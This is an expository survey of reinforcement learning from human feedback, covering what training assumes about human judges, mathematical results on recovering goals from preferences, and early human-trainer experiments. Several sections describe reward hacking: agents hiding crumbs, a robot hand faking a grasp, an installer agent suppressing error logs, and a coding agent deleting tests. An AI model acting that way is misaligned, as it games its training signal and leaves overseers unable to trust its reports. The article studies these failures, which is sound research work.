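# Human feedback in reinforcement learning: who the judge is and what people can reliably judge

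## How human judgements are used in training, and what is assumed about the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the score that the system learns to raise. The method grew out of work on simulated robots and video games. Since 2022 it has been a standard step in turning a language model, which on its own only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

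A *judge* is anyone whose evaluation of an AI system's behaviour is used to train it. An *annotator* is a judge who is paid to label or compare outputs. RLHF treats each judgement as slightly noisy evidence of a goal that the judge already has and can apply to any output they are shown.

### Reinforcement learning with one simple agent

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs no human judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. At each step the robot is in some situation, or *state*, such as having a cup near the table's edge and crumbs on the left. It then takes an action, such as moving its arm, which changes the state. The sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and nowadays it is usually a neural network.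 The *reward* is a number for each step, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward over a trajectory.

Suppose the designer gives 1 point for every crumb in the bin and takes away 10 for a broken cup. A trajectory with 20 crumbs and one broken cup earns 10 points. A slower one with 12 crumbs and no breakage earns 12, so training pushes the policy towards the slower style.

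The reward has to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings. If the designer rewards the robot for removing crumbs from its camera's view, it gets the same reward for sliding them under a napkin as for putting them in the bin. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

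The same vocabulary applies to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the prompt as the situation and the whole response as one action, and they write that most methods treat each prompt as a separate problem. A model that works for hours with software tools, however, produces a long trajectory in the form of a work log.

### Where a person comes in

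Training uses human feedback because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. A system could instead learn by imitating a person who demonstrates the task, but Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody can easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a very unhuman shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems which infer their goal from demonstrations struggle to do better than the demonstrator. With text, the gap between judging and demonstrating is smaller, but comparing two answers still takes much less work than writing an ideal one.

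The oldest way to use human judgement in training is live reward, in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two systems that interpret this signal differently. TAMER treats it as an estimate of how good the action is in the long run, while COACH treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than what the agent would currently do on average. If a trainer stops praising a robot once it has become competent, the silence counts against a good action under TAMER but is harmless under COACH. Live reward also takes a lot of human time, because training can require thousands of hours of experience and somebody would have to watch all of it.

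A judge can also compare two trajectories, or short clips of them, and pick one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and showed that a modest number of comparisons could train a deep neural network. Each correction gives more information than a comparison, because the person supplies a better version by moving the robot's arm to where it should have gone or by editing the answer. Users of a finished product can be judges too, through a thumbs-up button or, without intending it, through what they do next. Their ratings cost the company almost nothing, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that such data can be biased or deliberately sabotaged.

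People also shape the result in ways other than giving feedback. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that all reinforcement learning has humans in the loop, since somebody defines the problem, chooses what the agent can perceive and decides when it is ready for use.

### RLHF step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The procedure became standard.

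A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

Next, the model produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and an annotator ranked the answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields between six and 36 pairs of answers, depending on how many were ranked. The team used these pairs to train a *reward model*, a language model whose final layer is replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until the differences between them predict which answer the annotators preferred.

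The last step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. No person judged these answers during training, which relied on the reward model's scores even for kinds of answer that no annotator had ranked.

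A reward model is a fair guide only near the examples it has learned from. If training pushes too hard, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is *over-optimisation*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model they started with:

maximise: average reward-model score − (penalty weight × distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and refitting the reward model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it uses the same formula for how people choose.

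The procedure spread quickly because it worked well. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs a theory of how judges choose. Nearly all of RLHF uses one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

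Here r(A) is the *latent reward* of trajectory A, the number the judge is assumed to attach to it, which nobody observes directly. The *reliability parameter* β expresses how closely the judge's choices follow the latent reward. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess. The difference in reward between two clips gives the chance that a judge picks one over the other, just as the difference in Elo points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

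If A is better than B by exactly 1 point and β = 0.2, then exp(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the judge picks A with probability 1/1.82, or about 0.55, which is hardly better than a coin toss. With β = 1 the probability is about 0.73, and with β = 5 it is about 0.99. With β = 0 the judge chooses at random, however large the gap.

Fitting a reward model runs the formula backwards. If annotators choose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted reward of A ends up about 1 point above that of B. Liu and colleagues note that such data can only ever reveal differences, since adding 100 points to every trajectory would change no choice. The scale is arbitrary as well. A judge with β = 0.2 who faces a gap of 5 points also picks the better option with a chance of 0.73, and so the training papers usually leave β out, which amounts to setting it at 1. (The β in Ouyang and colleagues' equations is something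 else, the weight of the penalty for drift.)

Fitting a reward to people's preferences loses information about why they disagree. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. The annotators may be careless people looking at a clear difference, careful people looking at a near tie, or two groups with firm, opposing preferences. In all three cases, the fitted reward for A is 0.2 higher than for B.

Under the formula alone, the chance that a judge makes a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between the two options grows. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate even on easy cases, so they assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the chance of a correct choice at 95%.

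### Four assumptions about the judge

Casper and colleagues write the usual model of feedback out in full. It starts from a human "assumed to have desires consistent with some reward function", and the feedback depends on that human, the example on display and random noise. Taken together with the way developers pool the data, this comes to four assumptions:

1. The judge has a latent reward.
2. The latent reward is the same across occasions and across people.
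3. Feedback departs from it only by random error.
4. The judge sees and understands enough of the trajectory to apply it.

The judge may not have a latent reward at all. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots. Most people will give an answer when asked which is better, but it is doubtful that they had any view on goldfish poems beforehand. A preference that a person forms while answering, and that depends on how the question is asked, is called a *constructed preference*. Lambert also observes that even when people do hold firm views, a reward model reduces many separate desires to one number.

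Judgements are assumed to be the same across occasions and people because this simplifies the mathematics. Reinforcement learning uses a fixed number for a given situation and action, but human preferences drift, possibly within a single afternoon of labelling. Pooling judgements also hides whose preferences they are. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers. The annotators were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those users wanted.

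The assumption about error matters most for predicting what more data can fix. *Random errors*, which are independent between judgements and favour no particular answer, average out. For example, with β = 0.2 and a gap of 1 point between two answers, a judge picks the better one only 55% of the time. With 1,000 independent judgements, the chance that the better answer fails to win a majority is about one in a thousand.

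*Systematic errors* go in the same direction across judges or occasions, so they do not average out. Suppose answer A is 1 point better, but B sounds more confident and judges credit the confidence with 1.5 points. They will then choose as if B were half a point better. With β = 1 they pick A about 38% of the time, and another 10,000 judgements only make the reward model more likely to score B higher. More consistent judges do worse, picking A about 8% of the time with β = 5. Training then moves the policy towards confident-sounding answers, because the reward model scores them higher. Casper and colleagues cite an example in which asking annotators to choose text that met certain constraints could lead them to prefer evasive answers with little content.

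The same survey gives an example of judges who could not see enough. Researchers trained a robot hand to grasp an object, using judges who watched flat images of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object so that it looked like it was grasping the object, and the judges could not tell the difference. They had a clear goal and applied it faithfully to what they saw. Long answers and work logs raise a similar problem, since the judge may lack the time or knowledge to take them in even if everything is on the page.

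### Human judgement in training in 2026

Paid comparison is still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a language model released that July, states that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training material. Neither passage gives the share of the training signal that comes from people, and some of the reward now comes from other sources.

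One of these is automatic checking, in which a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or runs code against tests. No judge needs to read the output, though a person or an earlier process still had to supply the solution or the tests. For open-ended work that can't be checked this way, developers increasingly use an *AI judge*, a model that evaluates outputs in place of a person. The judge often works from written criteria. These may be general principles for all prompts, which developers call a constitution. Claude Opus 5's later training aimed at the values in such a constitution. The criteria may instead be a *rubric*, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines as a structured set of criteria for assessing performance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*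 (2026) cites recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, as signs that rubrics and program-based rewards have a place in large-scale training.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the reward is the share of criteria that the AI judge marks as passed. An answer that meets six of eight gets 0.75. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with this kind of reward, using prompts that each had about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. The AI judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps, and this low cost explains much of the method's appeal.

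The experts in that run wrote their judgement down before training and never compared the model's answers during it. Rubric writers therefore have to anticipate bad answers, whereas annotators have to recognise them on sight, and this brings back some of the difficulty of specifying a goal in advance. *CARE* (2026) describes how a policy can score well with a poor answer by exploiting a loophole in a criterion or finding a fault that no criterion covers, much as it can with a learned reward model.

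Models can also write the rubrics, but developers then need a way to check their quality. *Rubricon* (2026) used machine-written rubrics to train a model on health questions, then tested it on 500 held-out prompts using rubrics written by human experts. The training beat a rival method at every checkpoint. However, the AI judge that applied the expert rubrics was the same model that had scored the answers during training, so anything it tends to misjudge would affect both the reward and the test.

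## Mathematical results on recovering a goal from human judgements

RLHF infers the goal behind people's choices. Since 2017, researchers have tried to prove when this inference can succeed. They usually assume the learner has unlimited data, so more data cannot fix any failure that remains.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a goal

If a judge always picks the longer of two answers, four different explanations fit every choice she makes. She may want long answers and choose well, want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no goal and pick the longer answer out of habit. She may also want accurate answers and mistake length for accuracy, which many people would find the most likely explanation.

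Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a score. The *planner* is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Even if the observer can predict that behaviour perfectly, at least three explanations always fit:

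- **A rational agent with reward R.** R gives 1 point for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. The planner picks the action with the most points.
- **An anti-rational agent with reward −R.** The person's actual choices now score −1 and everything else scores 0. The planner picks the action with the fewest points.
- **An agent with no goal.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

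Any reward function fits the person's behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that when an AI system acts on a guess about the reward function, whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall in reward at least half as large as the worst possible. Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily help, because the observer in this argument already knows what the person would do.

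Scientists often prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Because running a planner on a reward function produces the behaviour, no explanation made of the two can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are also about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program.

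Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the right explanation was the shortest.

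The result only rules out learning a person's goal without any assumptions about how people err, which is a very demanding standard. People infer what others want every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a minimal set, with enough data, will suffice. For example, a developer could assume that the judge picks the better answer more often than not. This rules out the possibilities that the judge wants short answers or wants nothing. The judge may still be mistaking length for accuracy, provided that the longer answer is usually the more accurate one.

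### What the Bradley-Terry formula makes recoverable

The Bradley-Terry formula is a much stronger assumption of this kind. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about judges who see whole trajectories and choose by the formula. If β is known, the probabilities of all possible choices determine the total reward of every trajectory up to an added constant. The proof consists of inverting the formula:

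β (r(A) − r(B)) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the probability that the judge prefers A to B. A developer can apply this formula to every pair of trajectories, set one trajectory's reward to zero and calculate the others. The rewards of single steps may remain ambiguous, because different step rewards can add up to the same totals. This doesn't affect which policy is best, since that depends only on the totals.

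If β is unknown, developers cannot separate it from the scale of the reward using the data, since a judge with half the β and twice the rewards makes the same choices. The scale doesn't change the ranking, but it affects RLHF because training weighs the reward against the penalty for drift. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty weight. Reversing the signs of β and all the rewards also leaves every choice unchanged, so the data also fit the anti-rational agent. The formula excludes this agent only because developers require β to be positive.

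The formula can be partly checked against data. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C about 88% of the time. If the observed figure is 60%, no set of latent rewards fits all three percentages.

However, a systematic error can pass this check. If judges give confident answers an extra 1.5 points, their choices still fit the formula perfectly, with rewards that include the bonus. The comparisons don't show whether the judges value confidence or mistake it for quality. The theorem guarantees that a developer can recover the quantity that drives the judges' choices, but treating that quantity as their goal is a further assumption.

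### Errors in the model of the judge

No formula describes people exactly, so it matters how much an error in the model of the judge distorts the inferred goal. Lang and colleagues note that a wrong model of human choice can lead to wrong inferences about reward, citing *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Skalse and Abate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do. Most work on the effects of such errors concerns demonstrations rather than comparisons.

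*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example from a small grid world. A person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of the grid because a reward at the top is more than four steps away. A learner that assumes the person weighed both rewards roughly rationally infers that the top one cannot be much larger. In simulations with random environments and a driving task, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Learners that were given the type of irrationality sometimes inferred the reward better than they would have from a rational person.

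A slightly wrong model of how a person acts can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved this for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a joystick. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model and whose likeliest actions are the recorded ones, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

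The constructed person is very strange. They might often push the joystick to exactly 0.37 and almost never to 0.36 or 0.38, with such spikes at precisely the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice and prove a more hopeful result for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and the assumed person

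The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which RLHF also uses to measure drift. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

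They measured the error in the reward's parameters rather than in the performance of a system trained on it, because in some environments a small difference in reward leads to a large loss. The bound also guarantees a small error only when the developer's model is nearly right. A model that leaves out a 1.5-point bonus for confidence is wrong enough that the bound allows a large error.

### Pooling judges who want different things

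The results so far assume one judge with one goal. In practice, developers pool the choices of many people, and the reward model's input does not include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the judge's identity, the labelling instructions the judge followed and the day of the week.

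They proved that a reward model fitted to such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, a measure named after an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a judge prefers it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed set of options, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

The Borda count can favour an answer with much lower average welfare. Suppose 60% of judges value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If every judge picks the answer they value more, A wins the Borda count, even though its average value is 0.6 and B's is 4.

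| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of judges | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of judges | 0 | 10 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores A about 0.4 points above B, although B is worth far more on average. If the minority had valued B at 1 instead of 10, the comparisons would be the same, but B's average would be only 0.4, and A would have both the higher score and the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method limited to such comparisons can always rank options by their average value.

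The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

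This does not mean developers should always maximise average value. Calculating an average requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are, and a small group with extreme preferences could then outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

The Borda count also differs from majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. If we add an answer C to the case above, and every judge considers it slightly worse than B, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A still beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. Adding C has moved B to the top, although no judge has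 changed their view of A or B.

This gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Annotators could do the same to influence a model.

Pooling can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks options by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for each option, apart from some unusual distributions. Deviations caused by ordinary noise often meet these conditions, but those caused by a minority with a strong stake in one particular answer do not.

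Random mistakes can help, because people make more of them when they care less. If the judges in the two-answer case follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, because they prefer it by 1 point. The minority prefers B by 10 points and almost never picks A. A then wins about 44% of comparisons, so B wins more often. With β = 5, A wins almost 60% again.

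Real training does not fully match the theorem's assumptions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and the model itself changes while developers collect data. The Borda count is therefore best treated as an approximation of what reward models learn.

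Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Reward models then scored pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of cases, and one trained on all the labels did so in 25.1%. They also trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range indicating disagreement in the labels. Ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

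### When the judge sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues studied a single judge who has a fixed goal but sees only part of what the system did. The judge reads a log, considers what might have happened and estimates how much the log is worth on average. The judge then chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula. Under these assumptions RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to the judge, which need not be the policy that does the best work. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the truly best policy:

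- ***Deceptive inflation***: the judge overestimates the policy by more, on average, and it looks better than the best policy.
- ***Overjustification***: the judge underestimates the policy by less, on average, but it is worse than the best policy.

The word *deceptive* here refers to false beliefs in the judge and does not require any intention in the system.

Their main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The judge dislikes this, and a hidden failure loses 1 point more than a visible one.

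Suppose CUDA installs successfully half of the time. When the log shows only the driver, the judge considers it equally likely that the agent stopped after the driver, which is worth 1 point, and that it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. The judge therefore values the log at the average, −2. A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the judge rates a hidden failure above a visible one.

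| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average value | How it looks to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, a failure called deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates this agent by 1.5 points on average but does not overestimate the honest one. No amount of extra feedback from the same judge would change which agent training selects.

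A judge who thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that a silent log conceals a failure would rate honest logging higher, so training would select it. But a suspicious judge can also lead training to select the wrong action when the best thing to do is stop. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 point, but it also produces a silent log, so the judge values it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with honest logging is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly because the log shows any failure. Training therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail over stopping.

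This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In another of their examples, an agent prints a long log that the user would rather not read, just to prove that an installation succeeded.

They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, any worse policy that RLHF favours over the truly best one shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result extends to direct preference optimisation. In small experiments with a simulated judge, the learned behaviour switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly where they had predicted mathematically.

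### Modelling what the judge believes

Part of the problem is that the learner assumes the judge saw everything. If it knew what the judge believed on reading each log, it could interpret the feedback as being about those beliefs instead of the actual events. Lang and colleagues worked out how much of the goal this recovers. Two sets of trajectory values are indistinguishable if they give the same differences in average value between logs, where each average is taken over the judge's beliefs about what happened. The goal is recoverable, up to an added constant, only if no other set of values consistent with rewards for individual situations is indistinguishable from the true one.

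The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent included the command to discard errors. Both outcomes are worth 11 points, but the feedback depends only on their average. If the judge considers them equally likely, values of 21 with the command and 1 without it explain the feedback just as well. A learner that inferred those values would train the agent to use the command every time, even if the learner had a perfect model of the judge's beliefs.

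In a similar example with two other packages, Python and NumPy, the goal is fully recoverable. A silent log after the Python installation means either that the agent stopped there or that NumPy installed without a message. Other logs allow the learner to tell the value of these two outcomes apart:

1. It compares an immediate failure with an immediate stop to find the cost of a failure.
2. It adds this cost back to the value of a log in which Python succeeded and NumPy visibly failed, which gives the value of stopping after Python.
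3. It combines this value with the judge's known beliefs about silent logs to find the value of a silent success.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had learned a suboptimal policy. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. They also proved that, where no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered goal.

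Nobody can write down the probability that a judge assigns to every possible history behind a log, and people do not think that way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, higher-level properties such as whether a program works. (Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge work they could not judge well unaided.) Each trajectory has each feature to some degree, and its value is the sum of these degrees, weighted by how much the judge likes each feature. The judge's rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the judge believes are present. This model also covers judges who see everything but misunderstand it, for example by accepting a flawed proof.

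Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug, delete the tests that would expose it, or do both. The judge gives 4 points when the agent's report suggests an honest fix, and −2 when it reveals a fix together with deleted tests. A learner that knows what the judge believes after reading each report can work out that a fix is worth 4 points and deleting the tests is worth −6. If another agent fixes the bug but also deletes the tests, and the judge doesn't notice and gives it 4 points, the learner can correct the score to −2. But if no report ever leads the judge to suspect deleted tests, the learner cannot recover the −6, because it never affects a rating.

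Lang and Forré call a model of the judge's beliefs *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind. A model is complete if the linear span of the feature combinations the judge believes in at some point contains every combination that can really occur. The judge can be wrong about many individual cases as long as the learner knows which beliefs produced the ratings.

Since developers don't know the judge's exact features either, Lang and Forré relax this requirement too. They show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of goal and feedback that the true model allows. The substitute may contain many features that the judge never uses. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have had some success translating these into concepts that people recognise. Their paper is theoretical,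 and they present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test.

### How close real judges are to the assumed ones

All these theorems assume that judges behave in a certain way, and none can establish that real judges do. Lang and colleagues write that the Bradley-Terry model of choice is false in practice. They use it as an optimistic assumption because they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their examples. They also consider it unrealistic that people average over everything that could have produced a log.

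The theorems identify which quantities matter, but their values have to be measured in people. Calculating Hong and colleagues' bound requires knowing the divergence between real behaviour and the assumed model. In the hidden-context case, the right answer depends on whether the minority values B at 1 or at 10. In the CUDA example, training with a judge who is 80% sure that a silent log means a failure produces an agent that hides errors, while training with one who is 90% sure produces an agent that reports them. A developer would have to study the annotators they have hired to learn whether those annotators are closer to the first judge or the second.

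## Experiments in which people train agents in small environments

In a video game or a simple simulated world, researchers can write down the true reward, hide it from the agent and have people train the agent instead. They can then check the feedback and the resulting behaviour against the hidden reward, which nobody can do for a chatbot's answers. In the early experiments, people gave the agent rewards while it acted.

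### Early experiments with praise and criticism

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked people to teach a simulated robot by sending it rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a reward as the result of what the agent has just done. The teachers used rewards this way, but also to guide the robot's next action. Suppose the robot has put a bowl in the wrong place and is facing a spoon. A teacher who sends praise to mean "yes, take the spoon" makes the robot more likely to misplace the bowl again. Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to use guidance, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also found that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

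The teachers tended to give more praise than criticism, which is a problem for an algorithm that adds up rewards. Suppose a teacher gives a robot 1 point for each step towards a door and takes away only 0.5 for each step back. If the robot is five steps from the door, walking through it earns 5 points and ends the lesson. Stepping forwards and then back earns 0.5 points per round for as long as the lesson lasts, so after 11 rounds the robot has 5.5 points, more than it would have earned by walking straight to the door.

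*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) introduced a general framework for training agents by hand that avoids this problem. The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up the feedback that might come later. This makes sense if the trainer has already considered the long-run consequences. The robot in the example would walk to the door, because a step forwards has a higher predicted score than a step back. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris, where agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, which they reported was about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer. The instructions for a later version of the experiment, published with *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and 15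 minutes of training.

TAMER still assumes that the same action deserves the same feedback throughout training. But in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback depends on how well the agent currently behaves, and argued that this is a useful way to teach. A trainer might praise a mediocre action early on because it is an improvement, then criticise it once the agent can do better.

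Suppose a trainer judges each action against the agent's typical action. An action worth 5 points in the long run gets +2 while the typical action is worth 3, and −3 later, when the typical action is worth 8. An algorithm that averages the two signals scores the action −0.5. A worse action, worth 4 points, that the trainer judged only at the start scores +1, so it looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which later extended the method to neural networks, warns that ignoring the structure of human feedback can make an agent forget what it has learned.

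MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. They write that with such feedback COACH, unlike earlier algorithms for learning from human trainers, converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. They also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot.

### The 2017 experiments with short clips

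Christiano and colleagues replaced live reward with comparisons and tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds. They could choose a clip, call the two equal or say they could not compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

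Christiano and colleagues compared the agents trained this way with two other groups. One group learned from *synthetic labels*, made by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The other learned directly from the true reward.

On the robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did clearly better. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

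The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because the contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on certain stages of the game. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true reward with the standard algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score at first, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

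These comparisons are only rough, because each result with human labels comes from a single training run and one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks because time was short. They still show that ordinary people's judgements of short clips can provide enough information to train an agent on a fairly complex task.

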